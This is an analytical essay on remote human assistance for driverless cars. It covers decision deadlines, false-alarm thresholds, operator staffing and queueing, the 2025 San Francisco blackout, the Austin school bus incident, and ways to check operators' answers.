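The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that no research or federal standard has established how much latency would make remote assistance dangerous. A limit in milliseconds would probably be the wrong kind of rule in any case. The useful question is how old an answer may be before the vehicle should discard it, and this depends on what the operator was asked:

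- Whether a row of cones closes a lane will probably have the same answer in a minute.
- Whether a police officer is waving the car through may have a different answer in five seconds.
- Whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb may have a different answer in one.

May Mobility already blocks expired commands, though it did not tell the senator how soon they expire. A standard could require every company to set an expiry time for each type of question and report how often answers arrive too late. An expiry time would also protect against slow exchanges, which a median does not show.

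### Which actions can wait

Suppose a vehicle recognises a problem at a distance *D* ahead. It can keep its options open only until it reaches the last point from which it can still stop, so the time left for a decision is

*t* = (*D* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*

For a pedestrian 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, this gives 1.1 seconds. The equipment alone uses about half of that, and no operator could take in the scene in the time left. At 100 metres, the car has 6.1 seconds, which might be enough for a trained agent to answer a simple question. Participants in the laboratory needed 28 seconds, so the car would have to recognise the problem about 400 metres away to give an operator that long.

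Evasive steering leaves a remote human even less time. A car swerves when it is already too close to stop, so *D* is smaller than the braking distance and the time left is negative.

For a car that is already standing somewhere safe, by contrast, the limit disappears. This divides the decisions fairly clearly.

| Action, with moving cars at 50 km/h | Time before the car must commit | Can it wait for a human? |
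|---|---|---|
| Leaving a safe stop | Unlimited | Yes |
| Passing a parked van from a standstill | Unlimited for permission; a few seconds for each gap in traffic | Permission can wait, but the choice of gap cannot |
| Moving after a collision | Depends on where the car stands | On a quiet street, yes; in a fast lane, not for long |
| Changing lanes for a closure 400 m ahead | About 28 s | Yes, with a reasonably quick operator |
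| Braking for a pedestrian 30 m ahead | 1.1 s | No |
| Swerving around someone too close to brake for | None | No |

To let the car pass the van, the operator should decide whether it may cross the line and leave the timing to the automated driving system (ADS). If she approves a particular gap in the oncoming traffic, the gap may have closed before her answer arrives.

Existing services mostly ask remote operators for decisions that can wait. According to Motional's letter, its remote exchanges typically take place while the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly. But the questions may be getting harder. About 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles. By 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%, because the software had learned to get around them on its own. Static obstacles give an operator plenty of time, but if more of the remaining questions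 concern people and moving traffic, the operator's answers will go out of date sooner.

A central veto is hardest to use when the vehicle flags a manoeuvre while it is moving. If the vehicle continues at full speed, most answers will arrive after the manoeuvre has begun. It could slow down as soon as it sends the flag. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 50 km/h takes seven seconds and 48 metres, which gives a quick operator time to answer before the car stops. The car speeds up again if she approves, or stops and waits if she needs longer.

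This would give her a real chance to forbid a manoeuvre at ordinary city speeds, if the car has room to slow down and a safe place to stop. But each false alarm would also slow the car, delaying its passengers and surprising the driver behind, so the design is tolerable only if false alarms are rare.

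## False alarms and the load on operators

Dangerous manoeuvres are rare, so even a very accurate detector sends operators mostly false alarms. Each false alarm holds up a car and takes an operator's time. When many vehicles send alarms at once, the centre can fall so far behind that the waiting cars become a hazard.

### Choosing a threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, describes the choice of threshold. The risk scores of all safe manoeuvres can be modelled as one bell curve and those of all dangerous manoeuvres as another, further to the right. The curves overlap because some safe manoeuvres look as risky as some dangerous ones. The threshold *θ* is a vertical line through both curves, and the vehicle flags every manoeuvre to the right of it. Moving the line left reduces misses but adds false alarms. Reducing both requires a better detector, for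 which the curves overlap less.

Even a detector with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms when dangerous manoeuvres are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet makes 100,000 manoeuvres, of which 10 are dangerous, and that its detector catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector then raises 9 or 10 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, because safe manoeuvres outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to one.

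The same detector gives very different results at other thresholds. These figures assume that both curves are normal distributions of equal width.

| Safe manoeuvres wrongly flagged | Dangerous manoeuvres caught, out of 10 | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9 | 5,000 | 1 in 506 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 8.1 | 100 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.01% | 6.0 | 10 | 3 in 8 |

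Lowering the alert threshold does little to catch dangers that the vehicle does not recognise, such as an undetected cyclist. A threshold low enough to flag a turn across the cyclist's path would also flag nearly every other turn.

### What a false alarm costs

When the car is stopped somewhere safe, a false alarm only delays the passengers by a few seconds and takes perhaps 20 seconds of an operator's time. A false alarm in a live lane is more dangerous, because the traffic behind has to stop or swerve and may hit the car.

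A stopped car does the most harm when it blocks an emergency crew. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car stopped across a street in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, which had to reverse and take another route. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* describes the incident and quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management. She told a public hearing that police officers and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for stalled cars. A false alarm may not have caused the Austin stop, but a car waiting for an answer to one blocks the street in the same way.

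These costs lead to a rule for setting the threshold. Let *F* be the cost of a flag, *H* the average harm from a dangerous manoeuvre, and *k* the probability that the operator stops a dangerous manoeuvre that the vehicle has flagged. If *r* is the probability that this particular manoeuvre is dangerous, flagging it saves *r* × *k* × *H* on average and costs *F*. The vehicle should therefore flag a manoeuvre when *r* is greater than

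*θ* = *F* / (*k* × *H*)

Suppose that a dangerous manoeuvre does $100,000 of harm on average and that operators stop 80% of those they see. If each flag costs $2, the vehicle should flag any manoeuvre with more than a 1 in 40,000 chance of being dangerous. If waiting in a live lane raises the cost to $50, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,600.

The table shows the same effect. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 1% catches 0.4 more dangerous manoeuvres, which is worth $32,000 after allowing for operators' mistakes. It also adds 4,000 flags. At $2 each they cost $8,000, well below the benefit, but at $50 each they cost $200,000. A single fixed threshold is therefore a poor design, because the right threshold depends on where the car would have to wait.

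### Alarms that operators learn to ignore

The operator's success rate *k* probably depends on the number of false alarms. If only one flag in 106 is real, an operator who presses "go" every time is right 99% of the time.

Laboratory work suggests that people respond to fewer alarms when many of them are false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people a task while alarms of known reliability went off. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms, and so ignored many real ones.

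Evidence from real control rooms is more reassuring. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, analysed 495 collision alerts at American air traffic control centres and found that about 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly.

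That result may not carry over to driverless vehicles. Air traffic controllers were already watching the aircraft and had often acted before the alert sounded, whereas a remote operator first sees the street when the flag arrives. Alerts are also far more trustworthy when 45% of them are false than when 99% are. Operators would probably become careless at 99%, but how careless would have to be measured.

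If *k* falls because operators have stopped reading flags properly, the rule raises the threshold, so the vehicle should raise fewer flags. Halving *k* doubles the threshold. A designer who starts with a very low threshold to be cautious may end up with less protection than one who starts higher.

A centre could counter this by mixing recorded scenes with known dangers into the live requests, much as airport security staff are shown fake weapons on their X-ray screens. Operators would then see apparent dangers more often, and the centre could measure *k* directly. Ordinary performance figures would not reveal the problem. Waymo told Senator Markey that it measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and an operator who approved every flag in the example would score very well on both.

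### What 70 agents can handle

If a Waymo agent needs 20 seconds for each request, an assumption consistent with the company's "matter of seconds", one agent can answer 180 requests an hour. The 70 or so agents on duty can then answer about 12,600 an hour, or 4.2 for each of the fleet's 3,000 vehicles.

No centre can run at that rate, because requests arrive at random and a request that finds every agent busy has to wait. In the simplest queueing model, with one agent who takes *s* seconds on average and is busy for a share *ρ* of the time, the average wait is

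*W* = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

As *ρ* approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. An agent who is always busy has no spare time to clear the backlog that forms when several requests happen to arrive close together.

A large pool does much better, because all 70 agents are unlikely to be busy at once. The table gives the results of the standard formulas for both cases, assuming requests are independent and any agent can take any request.

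| Share of time agents are busy | Requests per vehicle per hour | Average wait with one agent | Average wait with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.36 | 80 s | Less than 0.1 s |
| 90% | 3.78 | 3 min | 0.8 s |
| 95% | 3.99 | 6 min | 3 s |
| 99% | 4.16 | 33 min | 26 s |

The pool of 70 (second column) is efficient, but its waiting times give very little warning of overload. At 95% of capacity, the average wait is only three seconds. At 105%, the centre receives 630 more requests an hour than it can answer, and the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts. After an hour, a new request waits three minutes. If requests arrive at twice the rate the agents can answer, a new request waits 60 minutes after the first hour.

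Waymo's real pool of agents is less flexible than the one in this model. Each request goes only to an agent with the right certification, so the 70 agents form several smaller pools, where requests start to queue sooner. Waymo can reassign work between its four centres, which helps if one is short of people but not if all four are.

According to its letter to the senator, Zoox monitors how busy its staff are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more staff, transfers sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road costs money, but it is the only one of these measures that still works when every operator is busy.

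A central veto would add to this load. Suppose each vehicle's software checks 100 manoeuvres an hour for danger (another invented figure). With the 1% detector, each vehicle would raise about one flag an hour, roughly a quarter of what Waymo's agents could answer if they did nothing else. At the 5% setting it would raise five, which is more than they could answer. The size of the staff therefore limits how cautious the threshold can be.

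### The request rates that companies keep secret

Waymo has not published how often its cars request help, so nobody outside the company can tell how close its agents are to their limit. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked all seven companies how often their cars request help, and they all declined to answer.

Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the ADS performs. That argument is reasonable because the count includes checks on whether a car is clean and the many requests that the ADS resolves before an agent answers. May Mobility objected that companies do not count requests in a standard way, so their figures would not be comparable. These objections are better reasons to publish several well-defined counts than to publish none. The counts could include requests sent, requests answered and answers that changed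 the vehicle's plan.

The figure also matters for judging whether a centre could cope with an unusually busy evening, which Waymo's argument does not address. For that, a regulator needs the number of requests per hour and the time each takes, whether or not those numbers are a good measure of the software's quality.

In November 2023, a few weeks after one of its robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise confirmed that its cars received remote help every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, said they received remote help for 2% to 4% of driving time.

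Cruise's rate gives a rough check on Waymo's staffing. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 in an average hour. At Cruise's rate, the fleet would send between 4,800 and 6,000 requests an hour. If each took 20 seconds, 70 agents would be busy 38% to 47% of the time, a comfortable load on an ordinary day. Waymo's real rate may well be lower, since it says improvements to its automated driving system have materially reduced requests per mile.

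### How many vehicles one operator can handle

Estimates of the right number of vehicles per operator vary widely, mostly because they assume different tasks. If a vehicle drives by itself for *N* seconds on average and then needs *I* seconds of attention, one person can serve at most *N*/*I* + 1 vehicles, a limit that robotics researchers call fan-out.

Remote driving is near the bottom of the range because *I* is large. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled trucks driven remotely. In one scenario, 125 remote drivers did the work of 250 drivers in cabs, or one for every two trucks. The right ratio depended on how long the service operator was willing to let trucks wait for a driver.

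Goodall's estimate, reported in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), is at the other end. Goodall assumed that an ADS needs help once every 397 hours and that each request takes five minutes, and calculated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. The same assumptions give a fan-out of nearly 4,800 vehicles per operator.

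Waymo has about 43 vehicles per agent, so Goodall's assumptions look far too optimistic for a service like Waymo's. The figure of 397 hours is the rate at which the ADS disengaged in Waymo's 2018 test drives in California, but a car may request advice many times without disengaging, because the ADS keeps driving. Nissan's claim of at least ten vehicles per manager falls between the ratios for remote trucks and Waymo, as expected for a task that includes painting a lane by hand.

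Fan-out is also an upper limit, because it assumes that an operator understands each new scene immediately and that requests never overlap. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) reviews earlier work that lists among the open problems the burden of switching between vehicles and the number of extra operators a centre needs while one vehicle takes up an operator's full attention. In the paper's own study, one operator handles requests that arrive in parallel. A second display in the interface shows the front camera of a selected vehicle so that she can monitor it.

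### When many vehicles ask at once

All of these calculations rely on averages, and most assume that requests are independent of each other. When that assumption fails, it causes bigger problems than a slightly wrong average does.

Suppose Waymo's fleet sends an average of 150 requests a minute, which keeps 70 agents busy 71% of the time. The agents can answer up to 210 a minute. If the requests are independent, the number in any one minute typically varies by about 12 either way and almost never exceeds 210. If they instead come in batches of 50, because each incident affects 50 cars together, the average is still 150, but the typical variation rises to about 87, and more than 210 requests arrive in nearly one minute in five.

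Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, treated staffing a remote centre as a problem of this kind, with requests that can arrive in batches. They calculated how many agents a centre needs for a given level of reliability, and related that reliability to the safety of the vehicles. Their approach suits events such as a stadium emptying or a sudden downpour, for which a centre can reasonably keep spare agents. But few companies would keep extra agents on the payroll for years in case traffic lights failed across a third of a city.

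### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out traffic lights across the area.

Waymo's cars treat such junctions as four-way stops, but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explained that the company had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

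Waymo (2026) gave the utilities regulator a fuller timeline on 30 January:

- **From noon**, some signals were dark, and for the first hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- **At about 3 PM**, Waymo began to bring some cars back because its own depots were losing power.
- **At about 5 PM**, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions until an agent replied.
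- **At about 5:55 PM**, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them.
- **The next day**, it resumed service outside the areas that still had no power.

Cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of junctions. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to collect him.

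The city's emergency services had trouble reaching the company. Dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. City supervisors held a hearing about the blackout on 2 March 2026. In its summary of the hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

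In its filing, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in an area where 829 of its cars drove at some point between noon and 11 PM. This is an average of about two stops per car. Accounts of the evening often get the number of stalled cars wrong. SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both report that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo added that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the other 63 or so.

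According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the regulator on 9 January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but declined to give the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret. Waymo voluntarily published the number three weeks later.

### Why a backlog formed

Waymo attributes the jam to a spike in requests. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that number does not easily account for a backlog. If the cars had sent a request at every crossing and each request had taken 20 seconds, the day's requests would have come to 39 hours of work, which seventy agents could do in 33 minutes.

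The number of agents on duty that evening may have been different, and the 7,000 crossings do not include cars that sent a request but did not get across. Even so, something else must have gone wrong. The requests may have come within a short period, or each may have taken far longer than usual because the junctions were full of cars and police officers. Perhaps only some agents had the right certification, or cars sent repeated requests. Requests from other cities would also have taken up some of the agents' time. Waymo did not say in either of its accounts which of these mattered.

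Smith also speculated that a company may have poor systems for ranking, queueing and reassigning requests when staff get more than they can handle, and that delays can then grow much longer than the staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo seems to have recognised a problem of this kind, since it told the supervisors that it was creating a triage system for operational issues.

Waiting cars can also lead to more requests, because a car stopped in a junction blocks the cars behind it, and those cars may then need help to get round it. In the threshold rule, the burden *F* of a flag rises steeply in a jam, because each new request also delays all the requests behind it. Cars should therefore ask for help less often when the centre is overloaded. Waymo's cars instead kept to a rule that the company had chosen for a small fleet on ordinary days.

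The cars' default of waiting when no agent answered made this worse. Waymo's cars usually work out what to do while they wait, but the company's filing describes cars at dark signals that stay put until an agent has dealt with the request. This left cars standing in junctions they were designed to cross without help, although waiting is a sensible default for one car beside a kerb.

Koopman told Fortune that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. The timeline supports his second point, since Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge, and each minute of delay during an overload lengthens the queue. His distinction between management and software is less clear, because the rule that made the cars wait was part of their design.

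### What Waymo changed

The most important change is that Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout and send this information to its cars, which affects whether they request help. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said that cars at dark traffic lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Staff also get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner than they did in December.

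Waymo told the supervisors that it had improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents and had given its hotline dispatchers more training. It would not say how many people it had added. From 1 July 2026, a California law requires robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds, which is much faster than the hotline had managed.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for a federal rule requiring companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman said that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. California's motor vehicle department and utilities commission said at the time that they were looking into the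 incident.

Backup staff would help with many kinds of surge, but Waymo's own solution is better for dark signals. Hundreds of cars were sending essentially the same request, to check whether the lights were really out, and one person can do that for a whole district. On a normal day, a single dark signal may mean that the car's cameras have failed to detect a red light, so it is worth checking. This is much less likely in a known blackout, so checking every junction adds little safety.

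Giving one answer for a whole district does carry a new risk. Power returns street by street, and a car still set for dead lights may too readily classify a working signal as dark. Under the old rule, an agent who overlooked a red light endangered one junction, but if a blackout zone stays on the map too long, every car inside it gets the same wrong information.

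## How reliable the human answer is

A remote operator can give the wrong answer even when the car is stationary, the connection is working and no other requests are waiting. The best-documented example is the school bus case in Austin, where the car was already behaving correctly when it requested help.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was approaching in the eastbound through lane nearest the centre. The street has no divider, so the car had to stop, and according to NTSB it was the first vehicle to do so.

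Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo car. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

The car was correctly waiting until the agent's answer led it to proceed. If every agent had been busy, the car might well have stayed there until the bus left, so a failed request could have been safer than an answered one. Waymo says that the ADS can reject bad advice, but it did not reject this answer. The agent was in the United States, so moving remote staff there from abroad would not by itself prevent this kind of mistake.

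The NTSB's preliminary notice does not explain why the agent answered "No", but the details suggest some possibilities. The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could be an answer to either. The passing cars may have briefly blocked the view of the stop arms. They may also have led the agent to think the bus was not loading, since drivers normally stop for one that is. A strobing light is dark between flashes, so a paused or stuttering video could make it look switched off.

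Five other vehicles passed the bus, presumably with human drivers who could see it directly. Some of the drivers may have recognised the signals and ignored them. Either way, human judgment was poor both at the scene and from Michigan.

### A software fault with the same result

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for months, for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the fault. The automated driving system (ADS) is designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes calculated that the car was blocking a stopped school bus, and drove on to clear the path.

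Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to this fault, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The recall report does not mention remote staff. A human with a veto might have prevented some of these violations, but only if the cars had flagged a manoeuvre that their software rated as considerate.

The violations continued after the update. On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had been adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

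The new inquiry is supposed to establish what caused the later incidents, so it could show how many followed a wrong answer from a remote agent and how many the software caused alone. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary notice in March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety specialist Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

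### Other mistakes, and a rescue

Like the Austin answer, the mistaken command that sent a Waymo car through a red light in January 2024 gave the car permission to go and concerned the state of a signal, which a person can normally read at a glance.

Tesla's cases differ because its operators were driving. In Houston in May 2026, a car stopped on a dead-end road. While a remote operator was helping it get out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). A driver in the car might also have missed the stump, but could have got out to look.

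Companies file crash reports only when there has been a crash, so Tesla's reports would leave out the many times a remote operator may have freed a car without hitting anything. Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in those reports ended in a collision is therefore nearly bound to be true.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that a remote human was driving in 5 of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes up to September 2026, but in none of the more than 2,700 crashes that Waymo and Zoox have reported since 2021. Remote staff at Waymo and Zoox advise the vehicles rather than drive them, so the zero mostly reflects the design of their services and doesn't rule out crashes that followed bad advice.

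Remote staff also help after crashes. On 23 January 2026, eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out between two stationary vehicles. The car had been travelling at 17 mph, and Waymo put its speed at impact below 6 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The girl fell, then got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane.

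According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent, again in Novi, called the emergency services after the Santa Monica collision and later directed the car to the kerb further up the street, where it waited for the police. The girl had walked to the kerb on the car's side, so it mattered that somebody could check where she was before the car moved. After the 2023 San Francisco crash, the Cruise robotaxi moved without waiting for such a check. The agent in Santa Monica could not have prevented the collision, which was over in a second or two, but was useful as soon as the car had stopped. The road safety regulator is still examining Waymo's response after the impact.

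### Why nobody can compute an error rate

Neither the number of questions nor the number of wrong answers is public, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company's cars have "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", but the cars may handle most of these without asking a human.

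The agents' error rate depends on how many questions they answered, and that number is missing. Suppose they gave one wrong answer about a school bus in ten weeks. If they answered 20 such questions a week, they were wrong once in 200, which would be alarming. If they answered 200 a week, they were wrong once in 2,000, which might be better than most drivers manage.

The count of wrong answers is also incomplete. Austin's cases became known because its school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car. If an agent wrongly clears a car to turn on an empty street, or holds one back for no reason, there is no public record of the mistake. Successful answers rarely become public either. The known cases are therefore examples of how remote staff can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this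 happens.

### What makes people answer wrongly

Koopman lists several reasons to expect mistakes. A remote assistant is less aware of the surroundings than someone in the car, and may have too little time to understand the scene. He also imagines an underpaid call-centre operator who will be reprimanded if a timer runs out, and for whom the easy choice is to press "proceed" and move on. Koopman bases these reasons on the nature of the job, not on experiments. Experiments on similar tasks support most of them, though none of the experiments described below tested people who assist driverless cars.

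One reason a person may miss a danger is that danger is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A remote operator would be in much the same position if only about one flag in a hundred were real.

Human answers also become less reliable when people work faster. *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015) compared how five radiologists read body scans at their normal pace and at twice that pace. They made major errors in 10% of the scans at normal speed and about 27% at double speed. This was a small pilot study, and reading a scan takes minutes rather than seconds. Still, a company that measures its agents on handling time should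 check whether the faster ones make more errors.

People also defer to a machine's suggestions, even in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%.

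The effect would be dangerous in a service that asks its operators to approve the vehicle's own plan. But it does not explain what happened in Austin very well. If the prompt there suggested any answer, it was "yes", and an agent who deferred to it would have kept the car waiting. Koopman also expects companies to give operators a chatbot adviser, which would add another suggestion to defer to.

Another problem is that a yes-or-no answer leaves out what the agent noticed. An agent who thinks "it's a school bus, but I can't see its lights" has no way to report that. The prompt also directs attention to one object, so an agent deciding whether cones close a lane may examine the cones carefully and never notice the worker behind them. More cameras alone would not fix this, since Waymo's agents can already see in every direction and rewind the video.

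Loss of attention matters mainly in designs where a person watches vehicles continuously. Norman Mackworth showed the effect in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. A supervisor who must catch dangers the vehicle did not flag has a similarly dull job. Waymo's agents instead answer separate requests as they arrive, so haste and habit are probably bigger problems for them.

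### When the vehicle checks the human

A human error does less harm if the vehicle catches it. Suppose operators wrongly answer "go" in 1% of dangerous scenes, and an onboard check detects the danger in 90% of dangerous scenes. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1% × 10%, or 0.1%, of dangerous scenes.

The remote human's answer and the check on it are not independent when the same fault, such as a dirty lens, affects both. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer. A remote human looking through that car's cameras would probably have lost sight of the officer at the same moment.

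Invented figures can illustrate the harm of sharing images. Suppose that one dangerous scene in ten produces a poor image, and that both judges do much worse on those scenes.

| Out of 100,000 dangerous scenes | Poor picture | Clear picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenes | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Human wrongly answers "go" | 910 (9.1%) | 90 (0.1%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Check would miss the danger | 9,100 (91%) | 900 (1%) | 10,000 (10%) |
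| Both fail | 828 | 1 | 829 (0.83%) |

The human is still wrong 1% of the time and the check still detects 90% of dangers, but they now fail together in 0.83% of scenes, more than eight times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their error rates. The check catches only 171 of the human's 1,000 errors because the other 829 occur in scenes where it is no better than the human.

A general formula gives the same warning. If *p* and *q* are the two failure rates and *c* is the correlation between the failures, the chance that both fail is

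*pq* + *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

With *p* at 1% and *q* at 10%, a correlation *c* of 0.1 raises the result from 0.1% to 0.4%. At 0.3 it reaches about 1%, so the check catches almost nothing. A company can measure *p* and *q* by testing its operators and its software separately, but it can find *c* only by testing both on the same scenes.

Both may fail more often than the table shows, because a vehicle requests help mostly when its software cannot interpret the scene. If every request came from a scene with a poor picture, both would fail in about 8% of the dangerous scenes.

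A better second check would use evidence that doesn't come from the cameras. Koopman mentions that bus-tracking apps publish the positions of school buses, which Waymo could have used to avoid them. The same data could be used to check the agent's answers. For example, if a tracked bus is standing at that spot at 7:55 on a school day, an answer that there is no active school bus should be reviewed. The data would not show whether the bus's lights were flashing, but it would be unaffected by glare on the lens.

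### Better questions and second opinions

The easiest remedy is to ask more specific questions. The Austin prompt could have been split into three: whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its red lights are flashing, and whether its stop arm is out. Each question would have a "can't tell" button that keeps the car waiting. The system can then compare the answers with what the ADS has detected. If an agent answers that there is no school bus when the ADS has clearly detected a large yellow one, the conflict is specific enough to justify asking again.

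If the extra questions add five seconds to a 20-second request, an agent can handle 144 requests an hour instead of 180. The delay seems reasonable for requests about school buses, red lights and possible pedestrians, but not for every request about a cone.

The system could also give operators a moment to take back an answer. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people missed far fewer rare objects when they could correct their last response. Many of the misses had apparently come from pressing the usual key too quickly. *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009) found that the misses persisted in harder images resembling X-rayed luggage. A stationary car could easily wait two seconds after a "go", so the delay is worth trying even if it only catches hasty key presses.

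A stronger measure is to require a second operator to confirm every "go". If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 decisions. But they look at the same pictures, so they would both be wrong more often than that. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested something similar in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), where people did a simulated flight task alone or in pairs. The pairs were just as likely as the individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but training people about this bias reduced such errors.

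The pairs worked together, however, so one member could rely on the other. A second remote operator should probably not know the first one's answer, or even that someone has already answered. Asking the second operator a different question would also help. For example, the first could decide whether the car may go, and the second could describe what the bus is doing.

If nine answers in ten are "go", getting a second opinion on each of those would raise the workload by 90%. At Cruise's old request rate, Waymo's 70 agents would be busy 72% to 89% of the time, up from 38% to 47%. A centre could manage that on a quiet day but would have little spare capacity for a surge. Restricting second opinions to the most dangerous questions makes more sense.

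Designers can work out which questions those are by requiring more evidence to go than to wait. Let *s* be the probability that going is safe, *H* the average harm if it isn't, and *W* the cost of waiting a little longer. Going is worthwhile only if the expected harm, (1 − *s*) × *H*, is less than *W*, so the car should move only when

1 − *s* < *W* / *H*

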